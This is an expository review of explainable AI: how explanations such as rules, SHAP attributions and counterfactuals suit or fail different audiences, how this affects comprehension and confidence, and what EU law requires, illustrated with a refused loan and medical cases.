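# AI explanations that do not fit their audience, and what they do to user confidence

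## What an AI explanation is and what it means to understand one

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to show why an AI system produced a particular output. It began with the expert systems of the 1970s, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as hand-written if-then rules. One of the best known was MYCIN, a research prototype at Stanford University that advised physicians on blood infections and could answer questions about its own reasoning. *The Need for User Models in Generating Expert System Explanations* (Kass and Finin, 1988) cites a survey in which physicians ranked this ability above every other requirement for a program that gives medical advice.

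MYCIN explained its reasoning by printing its rules. According to *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, the rules drew on 60 building blocks, each with an English template, so the program could turn any rule into a sentence. One rule reads, roughly, that if an organism is gram-negative and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) that it is *Neisseria*. When the program asked for a fact about the patient, the physician could type WHY to see which rule needed it, or HOW to see where an earlier conclusion came from. MYCIN answered "You said so" to one HOW question about a stain result.

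These answers were accurate because they reproduced the rules the program had run, but they could still leave out what a reader needed to understand them. Wallis and Shortliffe give an example in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*. A user asks whether MYCIN treats *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in the blood with carbenicillin, an antibiotic. The program answers yes and prints a ranking. The first choices pair carbenicillin with tobramycin, gentamicin or amikacin, and the second choices are those three partner drugs alone. The ranking is right, but the rule behind it omits that the two drugs in a pair reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections. A specialist would already know this, but a student could not tell from the answer why the patient needs two drugs. Wallis and Shortliffe responded with an early program for tailoring medical explanations, which means changing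 their content, order, wording or delivery to suit the user.

### Five kinds of explanation for one refused loan

MYCIN could print its rules as explanations because people had written them. Most current systems learn from data instead, and many of the resulting models contain nothing a person could read as a reason. Explaining these models usually requires running a second method on them after training.

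The main kinds of explanation are easiest to compare on a single case. A tutorial from AI Explainability 360, an open-source toolkit by IBM Research, trains several models on real applications for home-equity credit. The simplest looks at two things: a risk score, where higher is better, and the number of credit accounts that the applicant has paid on time. It predicts serious arrears if

- the score is 75 or lower and the applicant has 17 or fewer such accounts, or
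- the score is 72 or lower and the applicant has more than 17.

This rule is right about 70% of the time on applications held back for testing. Suppose a bank adopts it and a woman with 14 accounts and a score of 74 applies for a loan. She meets the first condition, so the bank refuses.

A *rule* explanation prints the condition that she met. With a model this small, the rule is also the whole model.

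A *feature attribution* scores how much each input contributed to the output. LIME, a common method, runs the model on many slightly altered copies of the application, fits a simple model to the results and reads the scores off that. SHAP, another, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a payoff among the players of a game. Here the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. The score for feature $i$ is

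$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of features and $v(S)$ is the output when the features in $S$ take the applicant's values and the rest take those of some reference case. In plain words: start from the reference case, swap in her values one by one, note how much each swap changes the output, and average over every possible order.

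Suppose the reference is someone with 20 accounts and a score of 80, whom the rule approves (output 1). Swapping in only her score or only her accounts leaves the output at 1, but swapping in both lowers it to 0. The feature swapped in second therefore causes the whole change of −1. Each feature goes second in one of the two possible orders, so each averages −0.5.

A *counterfactual explanation* describes what would have had to differ for the output to change. For her there are two short ones, since either 18 accounts or a score of 76 would have brought approval. The attribution does not show this, because two equal scores of −0.5 look like two problems to fix, when fixing either would be enough. But counterfactual explanations can also be incomplete, because most methods show only one alternative even where several very different ones exist. A banking demonstration in *Generating User-Centred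 Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021) uses the typical wording, telling a refused applicant to raise the average age of their accounts from 73 months to 80.

An *example* explanation shows similar past cases that the model decided the same way. A *free-text* explanation is ordinary prose, which may come from a language model or from a system trained on reasons that loan officers wrote down.

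| Kind | This refusal, explained | Data scientist | Loan officer | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | "Score 75 or lower, and 17 or fewer accounts paid on time" | Can look for odd thresholds before release | Can check that the bank used the right figures | Can see which limits she missed, if she knows what the score is |
| Feature attribution | Score −0.5, accounts −0.5 | Can spot an input that should carry no weight | Can see which parts of the file to re-read | Learns what counted against her, but not how much must change |
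| Counterfactual | "A score of 76 would have brought approval" | Can test how close a case lies to the boundary | Can advise her on a new application | Has a target to work towards |
| Example | "The model also refused an applicant with a score of 73 and 15 accounts" | Can hunt for mislabelled or unusual training cases | Can compare her with familiar cases | Gains almost nothing |
| Free text | "Your record of repaid credit is short for someone with your score" | Must first check it against the model | Can pass it on, after the same check | Can read it at once, but cannot verify it |

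The last column is a judgement about what each format offers, and others have made similar ones. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) argues that a comparison with "Person B" might help an AI engineer but is of little or no value to an applicant. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) gives the loan officer similar past cases, the applicant an explanation based on her own profile, and a bank executive a simplified copy of the whole model. These pairings come from reasoning about each person's job, which is a sensible start but doesn't establish that any of the three would understand their explanation.

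### Explaining without being understood

The philosopher Peter Achinstein set out conditions for explaining that leave room for such failures. In Kass and Finin's version, a speaker explains to a hearer why something is so when three things hold:

1. The speaker makes a statement intending that the hearer understand why it is so.
2. The speaker believes that the statement gives a correct answer.
3. The speaker intends the statement itself to produce the knowledge. Telling the hearer where to look it up does not count.

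All three conditions are about the speaker. For a program, the intentions presumably belong to the people who designed its explanations. A speaker who meets the conditions has explained, even if the hearer is baffled or isn't listening. Kass and Finin defend this by arguing that a fourth condition, requiring the hearer to understand, would make a failed explanation impossible by definition.

Achinstein gives understanding its own three conditions. The hearer must believe that the answer is correct and recognise what kind of answer it is, and the answer must stand in a suitable relation to the question. The student reading MYCIN's ranking could easily meet the first condition, since the program is an authority and the list looks medical. But the ranking doesn't suit the question, because the student wants to know why two drugs *rather than one*, and the ranking shows which treatments come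 before which others. Kass and Finin use the term "contrast class" for the alternatives that a questioner has in mind. They illustrate it with the bank robber Willie Sutton, who told a priest that he robbed banks because that's where the money is. The reply is true and explains why he robbed banks rather than something else, but that probably wasn't the priest's question.

Kass and Finin also separate explaining from justifying. Someone who justifies a conclusion only wants the hearer to accept the statement as support for it. A sentence can therefore justify a conclusion without explaining it. The applicant, for example, finds the free-text version reasonable but still can't say what the model did with her figures.

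The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built a similar division into its guidance. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose these principles for systems that are meant to be explainable:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its process. This sets no standard of quality.
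- **Meaningful:** the system "provides explanations that are understandable to the intended consumer(s)".
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Whether an explanation meets the "meaningful" principle depends on the reader. The same MYCIN ranking meets it for a specialist but not for a student.

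### What researchers measure

The second and third NIST principles correspond to intelligibility (whether a given user can follow an explanation) and faithfulness (how accurately it describes what the system did). An explanation can have either without the other. MYCIN's ranking was faithful but unintelligible to a student, while a fluent paragraph from a language model can be intelligible and have little to do with the computation. Phillips and colleagues expect some tension between the two, since detail that makes an explanation more complete can make it too difficult for some readers. They also distinguish faithfulness from whether the decision was right. Printing the two-condition rule above would always be a faithful explanation, even though the rule is wrong about three times in ten.

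Comprehension can also be objective or perceived. Objective comprehension is understanding as measured by questions with right and wrong answers. In one common test, people predict the model's decisions. They might be asked whether the bank's rule would approve someone with a score of 71 and 19 accounts (it would not), or whether it would have approved the refused applicant if she had had 18 accounts (it would). A user can work out both answers from the whole rule, but neither from "−0.5, −0.5" alone. Perceived comprehension is how well users say they have understood. It is easier to collect but much less informative about what they know. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites comparative work in which people's ratings of how explainable a system was correlated closely with their trust in it, but only modestly with their accuracy on the task.

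A careful trial tests what people understand and also asks for their own assessments. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, asked 8,860 adults three questions with fixed answers about a credit algorithm, such as which way debt-collection accounts pushed the decision. It separately asked them whether the information was sufficient and how confident they felt about challenging a wrong decision. The last question measures confidence in oneself, which is easy to confuse with confidence in the advice.

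From here on, confidence means how strongly a user believes that the advice is right, and reliance means whether and how far the user acts on it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make nearly the same distinction between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is observable behavior. They note that people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't much trust. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with following the AI's recommendations, so they accounted for about 18% of the variation. Lower trust also went with more use of the underlying evidence. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

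For this reason, some researchers measure behaviour instead of using a questionnaire. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) took this approach and found that counterfactuals giving a range of values raised reliance significantly above that of a control group, while counterfactuals giving a single value did not. This is solid evidence of what people did, but weaker evidence of what they believed, and it does not show whether they were right to follow the advice.

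Calibrated reliance measures whether people rely on advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis call it appropriate reliance. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Of the 729 results their search returned, only 22 were studies that measured calibrated reliance objectively, and 20 of those used novices, so there is little such evidence about professionals.

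### The claim that opaque advice undermines confidence

Advice is opaque to a user who cannot follow the reasons behind it. The belief that opaque advice damages confidence goes back to expert systems. Kass and Finin quote J. L. Weiner, who held that the credibility of such programs "depends on the user's ability to follow their reasoning". Phillips and colleagues are more cautious. They think one can assume that a failure to give reasons affects trust, because so many people call for explainable systems. That demand is weak evidence, though, since people may want reasons and still believe advice that comes without them.

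The claim also conflates two situations. In one, the bank's letter contains only the refusal. In the other, it adds "ExternalRiskEstimate −0.5, NumSatisfactoryTrades −0.5", using the names of those two features in the real data. The applicant cannot tell why the bank refused her in either case, but there is no reason to expect the same effect on her confidence. The bare refusal gives her nothing to judge, whereas the figures might strike her as nonsense or as the work of a sophisticated system. In support of the first reaction, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) cites evidence that explanations with too little meaning for users can lead them to underestimate a system's accuracy. Other trials have found overconfidence instead.

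An experiment that compares an explanation with no explanation tests only the effect of giving none. To test the effect of an explanation that doesn't fit its audience, researchers have to keep the advice the same, vary whether users can follow the reasons, and measure comprehension objectively to confirm that the variation worked. The two problems also need different remedies. A bank can fix missing explanations by attaching one to every letter, but if it attaches the wrong kind, its customers will have explanations that don't fit them.

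## Why explanations are built for engineers, and what the law requires

A company that decides to add explanations to its letters will usually start with the ones it already has, which its engineers mostly made for their own use. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang et al., 2019) documented this through interviews with about fifty people from roughly thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The other thirty or so, from companies, non-profits and universities, described how explanations worked in practice.

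Machine-learning engineers were the most common readers of the explanations, followed by specialists such as loan officers. Of the eight deployed uses Bhatt and colleagues list, five were for engineers and the other three were for loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None was for a borrower, a policyholder or someone whose review a moderator had removed. The interviews predate the chatbots that could now draft a letter to any of these people, so the proportions have probably changed.

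### Explanations as a debugging tool

One firm in the study helped lenders explain their credit-risk models. Before a launch, risk analysts used the Shapley values to check that the model relied on the same features as a human would. Customer-support staff could also turn the values into percentages, in sentences like "55% of the decision was decided by your age", with a note that age "positively correlated with the predicted outcome". The firm hoped to show these explanations to borrowers but did not yet do so. The wording is short and contains no symbols, but a borrower, unlike a risk analyst, may not know whether the "predicted outcome" was repayment or default, and she would need to know that to tell whether her age had helped her.

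Another company wanted to detect drivers' facial expressions on video. Its engineers used heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. The heatmaps showed that a detector for raised cheeks depended on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. This helps an engineer debug the detector, but a driver who saw the same heatmap would probably think the explanation was broken.

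Mismatches like this were one reason companies kept explanations in-house. They generally used a specialist's judgement as the standard for a good explanation, but the methods often produced explanations no specialist would have given, partly because the models had learned correlations with no causal basis. An accurate explanation of such a model could therefore look like a bad one. Some kinds of explanation also took too long to compute while a customer waited, realistic counterfactuals were hard to find, and explanations could leak private information. Many organisations had never decided what they wanted explanations for. One research scientist recalled that "explainability was strongly advised and marketed by higher-ups", and Bhatt and colleagues add that it sometimes became a checkbox.

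Nobody gave as a reason that borrowers had tried the explanations and failed to understand them, and companies that had never shown a borrower an explanation could not have known whether this was true. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) describes a follow-up day-long workshop for academics, industry experts, legal scholars and policymakers, held because little earlier work had brought these groups together to talk.

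### Metrics that leave out the reader

Engineers still need some way to choose between, say, LIME and SHAP. For the eight uses in the study, they relied on criteria that a computer can calculate. The most common was completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its output for the reference case:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x)-f(x_0)$$

The refused loan applicant's two scores of −0.5 add up to −1, which matches the output's fall from 1 to 0, so her explanation passes. Sensitivity measures how much the scores move when the input changes slightly. A common test of faithfulness is to remove the highest-scoring inputs and check whether the output shifts accordingly. For counterfactuals, the engineers measured the distance between the original case and the altered one.

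All of these metrics are calculated from the model, the input and the explanation, without any information about the reader. If the bank renamed "risk score" to "ExternalRiskEstimate", or printed the letter in a language the applicant doesn't speak, every metric would stay the same. A team could therefore improve its results for years without making its explanations easier to understand.

The metrics are still useful, because an unfaithful explanation will lead an engineer to fix the wrong thing and a borrower to challenge the wrong thing.

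### Engineers writing for patients

In *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors*, Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues (2025) tested what engineers produce when told to write for users. Their 124 participants were taking a graduate course on software engineering and machine learning, and most had already worked as software engineers or data scientists.

The assignment concerned an imaginary device that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The device was a smartphone with a special lens. A model graded the disease from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) using a photograph of the retina and the patient's age and gender. Nurses or volunteers would use the device in mobile clinics and patients' homes. Participants could use a pre-trained model, and had to build web pages that explained the system in general and two individual diagnoses. They chose which readers to write for. They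 also had to judge whether their pages complied with a policy, support that judgment with evidence and describe what they found difficult. The researchers planned for about eight hours of work, after two lectures and a lab session that mostly covered methods such as LIME.

Each participant received one of six versions of the policy at random. The short version was a single sentence from the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which calls for plain-language documentation and explanations that are "clear, timely, and accessible". The long version added specific requirements, such as writing anything for untrained users at an eighth-grade reading level (age 13 to 14). Either version could state that its purpose was to help people and AI work together, state that it was to preserve individual dignity, or state no purpose.

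The researchers then graded the pages on nine of the policy's requirements. They found that 82% reported how accurate the model was, 61% described the system and the model's role in it, and 68% explained individual diagnoses clearly enough for at least a machine-learning expert to follow. Only 2% were clear and accessible to their intended users.

Most participants (81%) named medical professionals among their readers, about half named patients, and only 3% wrote solely for technical staff. But 98% explained the diagnosis by marking regions of the retina photograph, often without saying how to read the marks. Most also included a confusion matrix, a table that counts each kind of right and wrong answer. Abba Omar and colleagues had hoped for something much simpler: what the grade means, that it may be wrong, and how to decide what to do next.

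Participants who received the long policy were more likely to mention the system's limitations and explain how to report misuse, although many still left these out. The policy specified a reading level but made no detectable difference to whether the language was clear (p = 0.97). The stated purpose mattered even less, and the researchers could guess it from a page only when the page contained the word "dignity".

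Participants were also poor judges of their own writing. The researchers agreed with two of the 31 who offered evidence that their explanations were clear. One participant called the language "very plain and accessible" and pointed out that the page explained what a confusion matrix is, apparently without considering that a patient might not need one.

Abba Omar and colleagues describe four ways the pages failed. A few participants misunderstood the methods; one printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Many others wrote notes that only a colleague with the same training could follow. The most common fault was giving everyone the same explanation, so a patient received a chart that might have helped a nurse. Very few participants fitted the explanation into the work of a clinic. For instance, some pages showed that the model was less reliable for certain groups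 but did not advise the nurse to take extra care with them.

The researchers argue that the participants failed to imagine their audience. They draw on Linda Flower and John Hayes's theory of writing, which says that people solve only the problems they define for themselves. A participant who sets out to cover every item in a policy will do that, but may never consider what a patient wants to know. The researchers propose having students write for specific people, revise, and test the result on a real user.

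This fits the pages well, but the experiment didn't test it against other causes. The course had taught participants nothing about diabetic retinopathy, and someone who doesn't know what a grade of 2 means for a patient can't explain it, even if they picture the patient vividly. Some participants also thought the job wasn't theirs. One wrote that engineers "should be spending more time working on actual systems". If that attitude is common, companies might do better to give the writing to someone else than to train engineers to imagine the patient.

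The 2% figure also has limitations. The researchers judged the pages themselves, without input from patients or nurses, and concede that they may have been harsher than ordinary users. Every version of the policy required accessible language, so the experiment compares a brief requirement with a detailed one and can't show what participants would have written with no requirement.

### What European law requires

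The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, has a similar requirement. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Under Article 12, companies must provide it in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, using clear and plain language". For years it was unclear what these articles required in practice. The main authority is now *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union in a case about a phone contract.

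A mobile operator in Austria had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score, which suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she was owed a better explanation, and CK went back to court to have that decision enforced. There, a court-appointed expert concluded that the agency should give her at least

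- the personal data it had used,
- the mathematical formula behind the score,
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

A data scientist could check the score with this list, but most phone customers could not. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. Even if its system is complex, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used. The Court reasoned that the right to an explanation exists so that people can contest an automated decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. A company also can't refuse outright by citing trade secrets. It has to show the disputed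 material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

The Court also suggested that an explanation might be acceptable if it showed people how much the result would have changed had their personal data been different, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. By this standard, "A score of 76 would have brought approval" has a fair chance of satisfying a judge, while "ExternalRiskEstimate −0.5" probably doesn't.

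The EU's AI Act adds two duties for high-risk systems, which include many used in lending and hiring. Article 13 covers what a provider, the company that supplies the system, must give a deployer, the organisation that uses it. The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* describes how the provider's instructions give the deployer what it needs to explain a decision. Those instructions are written for a deployer such as a bank, which still has to translate them for its customers.

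Article 86 of the EU AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets people obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer if a decision significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it, and an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, raises the question of what it adds if the GDPR already includes a right to an explanation. One answer is that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover those made solely by a machine, whereas Article 86 can also apply when a loan officer makes the final decision based on a model's output.

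| Provision | Who must explain | To whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 12 and 15 | The company that controls the data | The person the decision is about | 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider | The deployer | 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | The person affected | 2 August 2026, with the complications below |

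Article 13's later dates come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the main high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 86 is in a different chapter and kept its original date, but it depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which don't apply to lending until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. For now, the GDPR matters more to a refused borrower, because Article 86, read literally, offers little before December 2027 and perhaps nothing after that if the bank keeps its old model. Enforcement of the Act is also patchy. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reports that only a limited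 number of member states had told the European Commission whom to contact about supervision.

### Whether such rules can produce understanding

The legal wording is very close to the policies that Abba Omar and colleagues gave their participants. If companies respond as those participants did, customers will receive more information without finding it any easier to understand. The long policy mainly helped with requirements that a writer can meet by adding a paragraph, and participants still missed some of those. Almost nobody named the organisation responsible for the device, although every version of the policy required it.

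This is a problem for proposals that would add to what an explanation must contain. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer organisation, applies the *Dun & Bradstreet* standard to Article 86. It calls for official guidelines, without which the right "risks becoming a purely formal obligation". BEUC wants explanations to help people spot breaches of the law, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight. That would be useful to someone preparing a complaint, but the bank would have to fit more into a letter that is supposed to be concise.

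A company that may be fined has stronger reasons to comply than a student whose grade didn't depend on it, and the company can hire designers and lawyers. But CK's case suggests that legal pressure may not be enough, and that officials can be as poor at judging an explanation as the people who wrote it. Dun & Bradstreet gave her no further information after the 2019 decision, and the city authority responsible for enforcing that decision concluded that the company had done its duty.

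A better rule would require companies to test their explanations on the people who will receive them. The long policy in the experiment required evidence that the documentation worked, but participants mostly pointed to the relevant part of their own pages. A regulator could ask for evidence that is harder to fake, such as answers to the right-or-wrong questions that Belton and colleagues put to members of the public about a credit algorithm. The Court's suggestion about different personal data might also help, since it calls for a specific answer that an engineer can calculate and a judge can check. Such an explanation would still need testing on readers, because "A score of 76 would have brought approval" doesn't help an applicant who doesn't know what the score measures or how to raise it.

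## How users misread explanations that do not fit them

A borrower who doesn't know what her score measures may not realize she is missing information. She will probably guess, and then treat her guess as part of the explanation. Researchers have observed members of the public, doctors and even data scientists doing this, for several reasons.

### Not knowing what a term or chart means

In the interviews behind *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, professionals who treat heart disease looked at three kinds of explanation: a SHAP diagram, a table of counterfactuals, and a rule from Anchors. Anchors searches for conditions that are enough to produce the model's output in a single case.

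Some users were confused about what the SHAP values meant. Some read the counterfactuals as a sequence of steps, although each was a separate scenario. Others didn't know where the thresholds in the rules came from. This is understandable, because thresholds in medicine usually come from clinical guidelines, and users can't tell from a rule alone that an algorithm chose the number.

Misreading the table could change what a doctor tells a patient. Suppose one row shows that lower blood pressure would reduce the patient's predicted risk, and the next shows that lower cholesterol would. A doctor who reads these rows as steps in a plan rather than as alternatives will think the patient needs both.

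Seven of the professionals misunderstood something about the SHAP diagram, but only one complained that it was hard to understand, so at least six misread it without reporting any difficulty.

In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tested whether replacing the chart with words would help. They used a tool that estimates cancer risk, and their participants were members of the public and people with some medical training. They compared SHAP charts with a simpler method, shown as either a chart or text, that removes one input at a time and records how the output changes. Participants mostly felt that they understood the text better than the SHAP chart, and trusted it more, but there was no evidence that they answered questions about it more accurately.

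*Impact of Explanation Techniques and Representations on Users' Comprehension and Confidence in Explainable AI* (2025), by Delaunay, Galárraga and colleagues, compared feature attributions, rules and counterfactuals, each presented as text and as graphics. The kind of explanation mainly affected how well people understood it, while the format mainly affected how confident they were. A bank that replaces its charts with text may therefore make customers more confident without improving their understanding.

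### Answering a question the user did not ask

Users can also understand an explanation and still not learn what they needed from it. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands about software that advises on clinical decisions. The AI experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance metrics. The clinicians wanted to know how to use the output and what action to take, and their needs varied with their role and the clinical situation. A model's average accuracy is little help to a nurse who is deciding whether to call a doctor immediately.

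Users can misread an explanation that does not fit them when they assume it answers their own question. The refused loan applicant wants to know how to get the loan, so she may treat her two scores of −0.5 as a list of things to change, although they show only what counted against her.

Different groups may also prefer different answers about the same case. The news report *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study that used clinical scenarios. Physicians and "patient proxies" (people standing in for patients) both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the proxies were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals. Perhaps patients care more about what would change their result, while physicians want to know whether the diagnosis makes medical sense. But satisfaction is a poor guide to comprehension, and counterfactuals are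 harder to understand than they seem.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can tell what an explanation leaves out. They recruited 200 UK adults online, about four in five of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning.

The participants read about models that used up to seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI), to classify people as having a high or low risk of a chronic disease. About half the participants saw explanations of a decision tree, which classifies people through a series of branching questions. The others saw explanations of a logistic regression, which weights the measurements, adds them up and converts the total into a probability. Xuan and colleagues chose these models because their workings are fully visible, so every explanation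 could be faithful to the model and inaccurate explanations could not be the cause of a misreading.

Each participant saw four explanations in random order:

- **Feature importance:** a bar chart of how much the model relied on each measurement overall. Unlike a feature attribution, it doesn't describe any one person's result, and it doesn't show whether a higher value raises or lowers the risk.
- **Decision surface:** a map of how one person's prediction would change if two measurements varied and the rest stayed the same.
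- **Counterfactual:** a sentence giving the smallest change to two measurements that would have reversed the prediction.
- **Model architecture:** the tree itself, or the regression equation with a table of its weights.

The researchers used a different disease and a different person for each explanation so that participants would not carry information over from one to the next.

For each explanation, participants then judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained the information needed to judge only one of them, so the right answer for the other was always "cannot infer". For example, in one counterfactual explanation, a high-risk person would have been at low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 29. Participants could work out that lowering BMI alone to 29 would not have been enough, because the explanation described the smallest change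 that worked. But they couldn't work out whether glucose and BMI were the most influential of the seven measurements, because another measurement might have mattered more without being part of the smallest change.

| Explanation | A tempting conclusion that it doesn't support | Correct about what it contained | Correct about what it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | The two measurements on the map matter most | 85% | About 24% |
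| Feature importance | Raising an important measurement raises the risk | 68% | About 20% |
| Counterfactual | The two measurements in the sentence matter most | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | The measurement at the top of the tree matters most | 50% | About 27% |

Xuan and colleagues report the 39% directly, and the three approximate figures follow from their regression coefficients. Random guessing would have been right 33% of the time, so for three of the four explanations people did worse than chance at recognising what was missing.

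Test-taking habits could explain some of this. People expect a question to have an answer, and participants chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times in eight, although it was correct four times. But a borrower reading a letter from her bank has even less reason to suspect that the answer is missing, because the letter doesn't include "cannot infer" as an option.

Participants also rated from 0 to 100 how certain they were of each answer, which is separate from their confidence in the model's advice. On questions about what an explanation contained, people who answered correctly were more certain than people who didn't. But on questions about what it left out, people who invented an answer were more certain than those who recognised that there wasn't one. This reversal was statistically significant for feature importance and model architecture but not for the other two. Participants who did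 well on questions about what the explanations contained were no better than the rest at noticing what was missing.

The paper's title refers to a stronger claim, that explanations that are easier to understand are also more misleading. The evidence is mixed. Participants found the model architecture hardest to understand, but they were not significantly better at spotting its gaps than those of the two easiest explanations. Only the counterfactual's gaps were easier to spot. Participants also rated it the least detailed of the four, which may have made them more cautious about it. The comparison between the two models fits the claim better, since people missed more gaps in explanations of the decision tree, which looks simpler than an equation. The study provides good evidence that people over-interpret all four kinds of explanation, but weaker evidence that clarity is the cause.

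### Covering one explanation's gaps with another

A bank's list of the conclusions customers shouldn't draw would be very long. In the follow-up *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) propose adding a second explanation that covers what readers are most likely to get wrong.

A designer starts by listing what the main explanation contains and which missing facts readers tend to invent. The designer then looks for a second explanation that adds something new, perhaps at a different level of detail, without repeating too much. The two also need enough in common for the reader to connect them. Finally, the designer estimates how much the second explanation, $Y$, adds to the first, $X$:

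$$IG(Y,X)=H(Y)-I(X;Y)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the amount of intelligible information in the second explanation and $I(X;Y)$ is the amount the two explanations share. If the second contained ten units and shared four with the first, it would add six. Some overlap is useful even though it reduces the gain, because two explanations with nothing in common would leave the reader to reconcile them.

Xuan and colleagues illustrate the idea with a prediction of heart attack risk. A feature attribution shows that cholesterol contributed most, so a patient might conclude that lowering cholesterol would be enough. A counterfactual shows that a modest drop in blood pressure combined with more exercise would lower the risk. But a patient who saw only the counterfactual might think that blood pressure and exercise contributed most, which the attribution corrects. Seeing both explanations would also help the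 loan applicant, since the counterfactual would keep her from reading her attribution as a list of things to change.

The paper suggests estimating $H$ from things like an explanation's length and number of features, but it doesn't specify how to combine them. This limits the formula's usefulness, because two designers could easily get different numbers for the same pair. For now, the choice depends on their judgement.

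Nobody has yet tested the framework on users either, and there are reasons to doubt that it will work as intended. In the earlier experiment, people were right about the contents of a counterfactual only 53% of the time, so adding one to a letter could introduce a new misreading along with the correction. The earlier paper suggests pairing a counterfactual with feature importance for the model as a whole, but the later one uses that pair as an example of two explanations that readers would struggle to connect, and recommends a feature attribution for the individual instead. Alternatively, a chatbot could correct unsupported conclusions as users voice them, which avoids having to predict them all.

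### Taking numbers as proof of competence

Users sometimes take the presence of figures in an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, without trying to interpret them. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues studied this in *The Who in XAI* (2024), which compared people with and without a background in AI.

Participants watched simulated robots carry out a task. One robot gave reasons for its moves in ordinary sentences, another announced its moves in sentences without giving reasons, and a third displayed only numbers, which were its estimates of how well each possible move would turn out. Someone who knew what the numbers meant could tell from them which move the robot rated highest, but not why.

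People with and without an AI background both trusted the numbers more than was justified. Those with an AI background associated numbers with logical, algorithmic reasoning and thought they might be useful for diagnosing problems, even when they couldn't explain what the numbers meant. Those without one tended to treat the numbers as a sign of intelligence, partly because they couldn't follow them. The two groups would need different corrections, because a label explaining the numbers might show a programmer how little they reveal but impress a member of the public as much as the numbers themselves.

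But some people give numbers little weight. Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, asked 275 Spanish healthcare professionals to rate their trust in AI systems across 16 written scenarios. The system's stated accuracy had a small effect (0.10). Explainability had a much larger effect (0.63), similar to those of a familiar interface (0.71) and colleagues' agreement (0.64).

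These results are compatible if people respond differently to accuracy figures than to raw numbers from inside the system. Clinicians may have learned to discount claims about results, such as accuracy figures. Raw numbers look more like a record of how the system reached its answer, so people may treat them as an explanation. This is a guess, because neither study compared the two kinds of number directly. Also, the Spanish professionals rated descriptions of systems and might behave differently with a real one.

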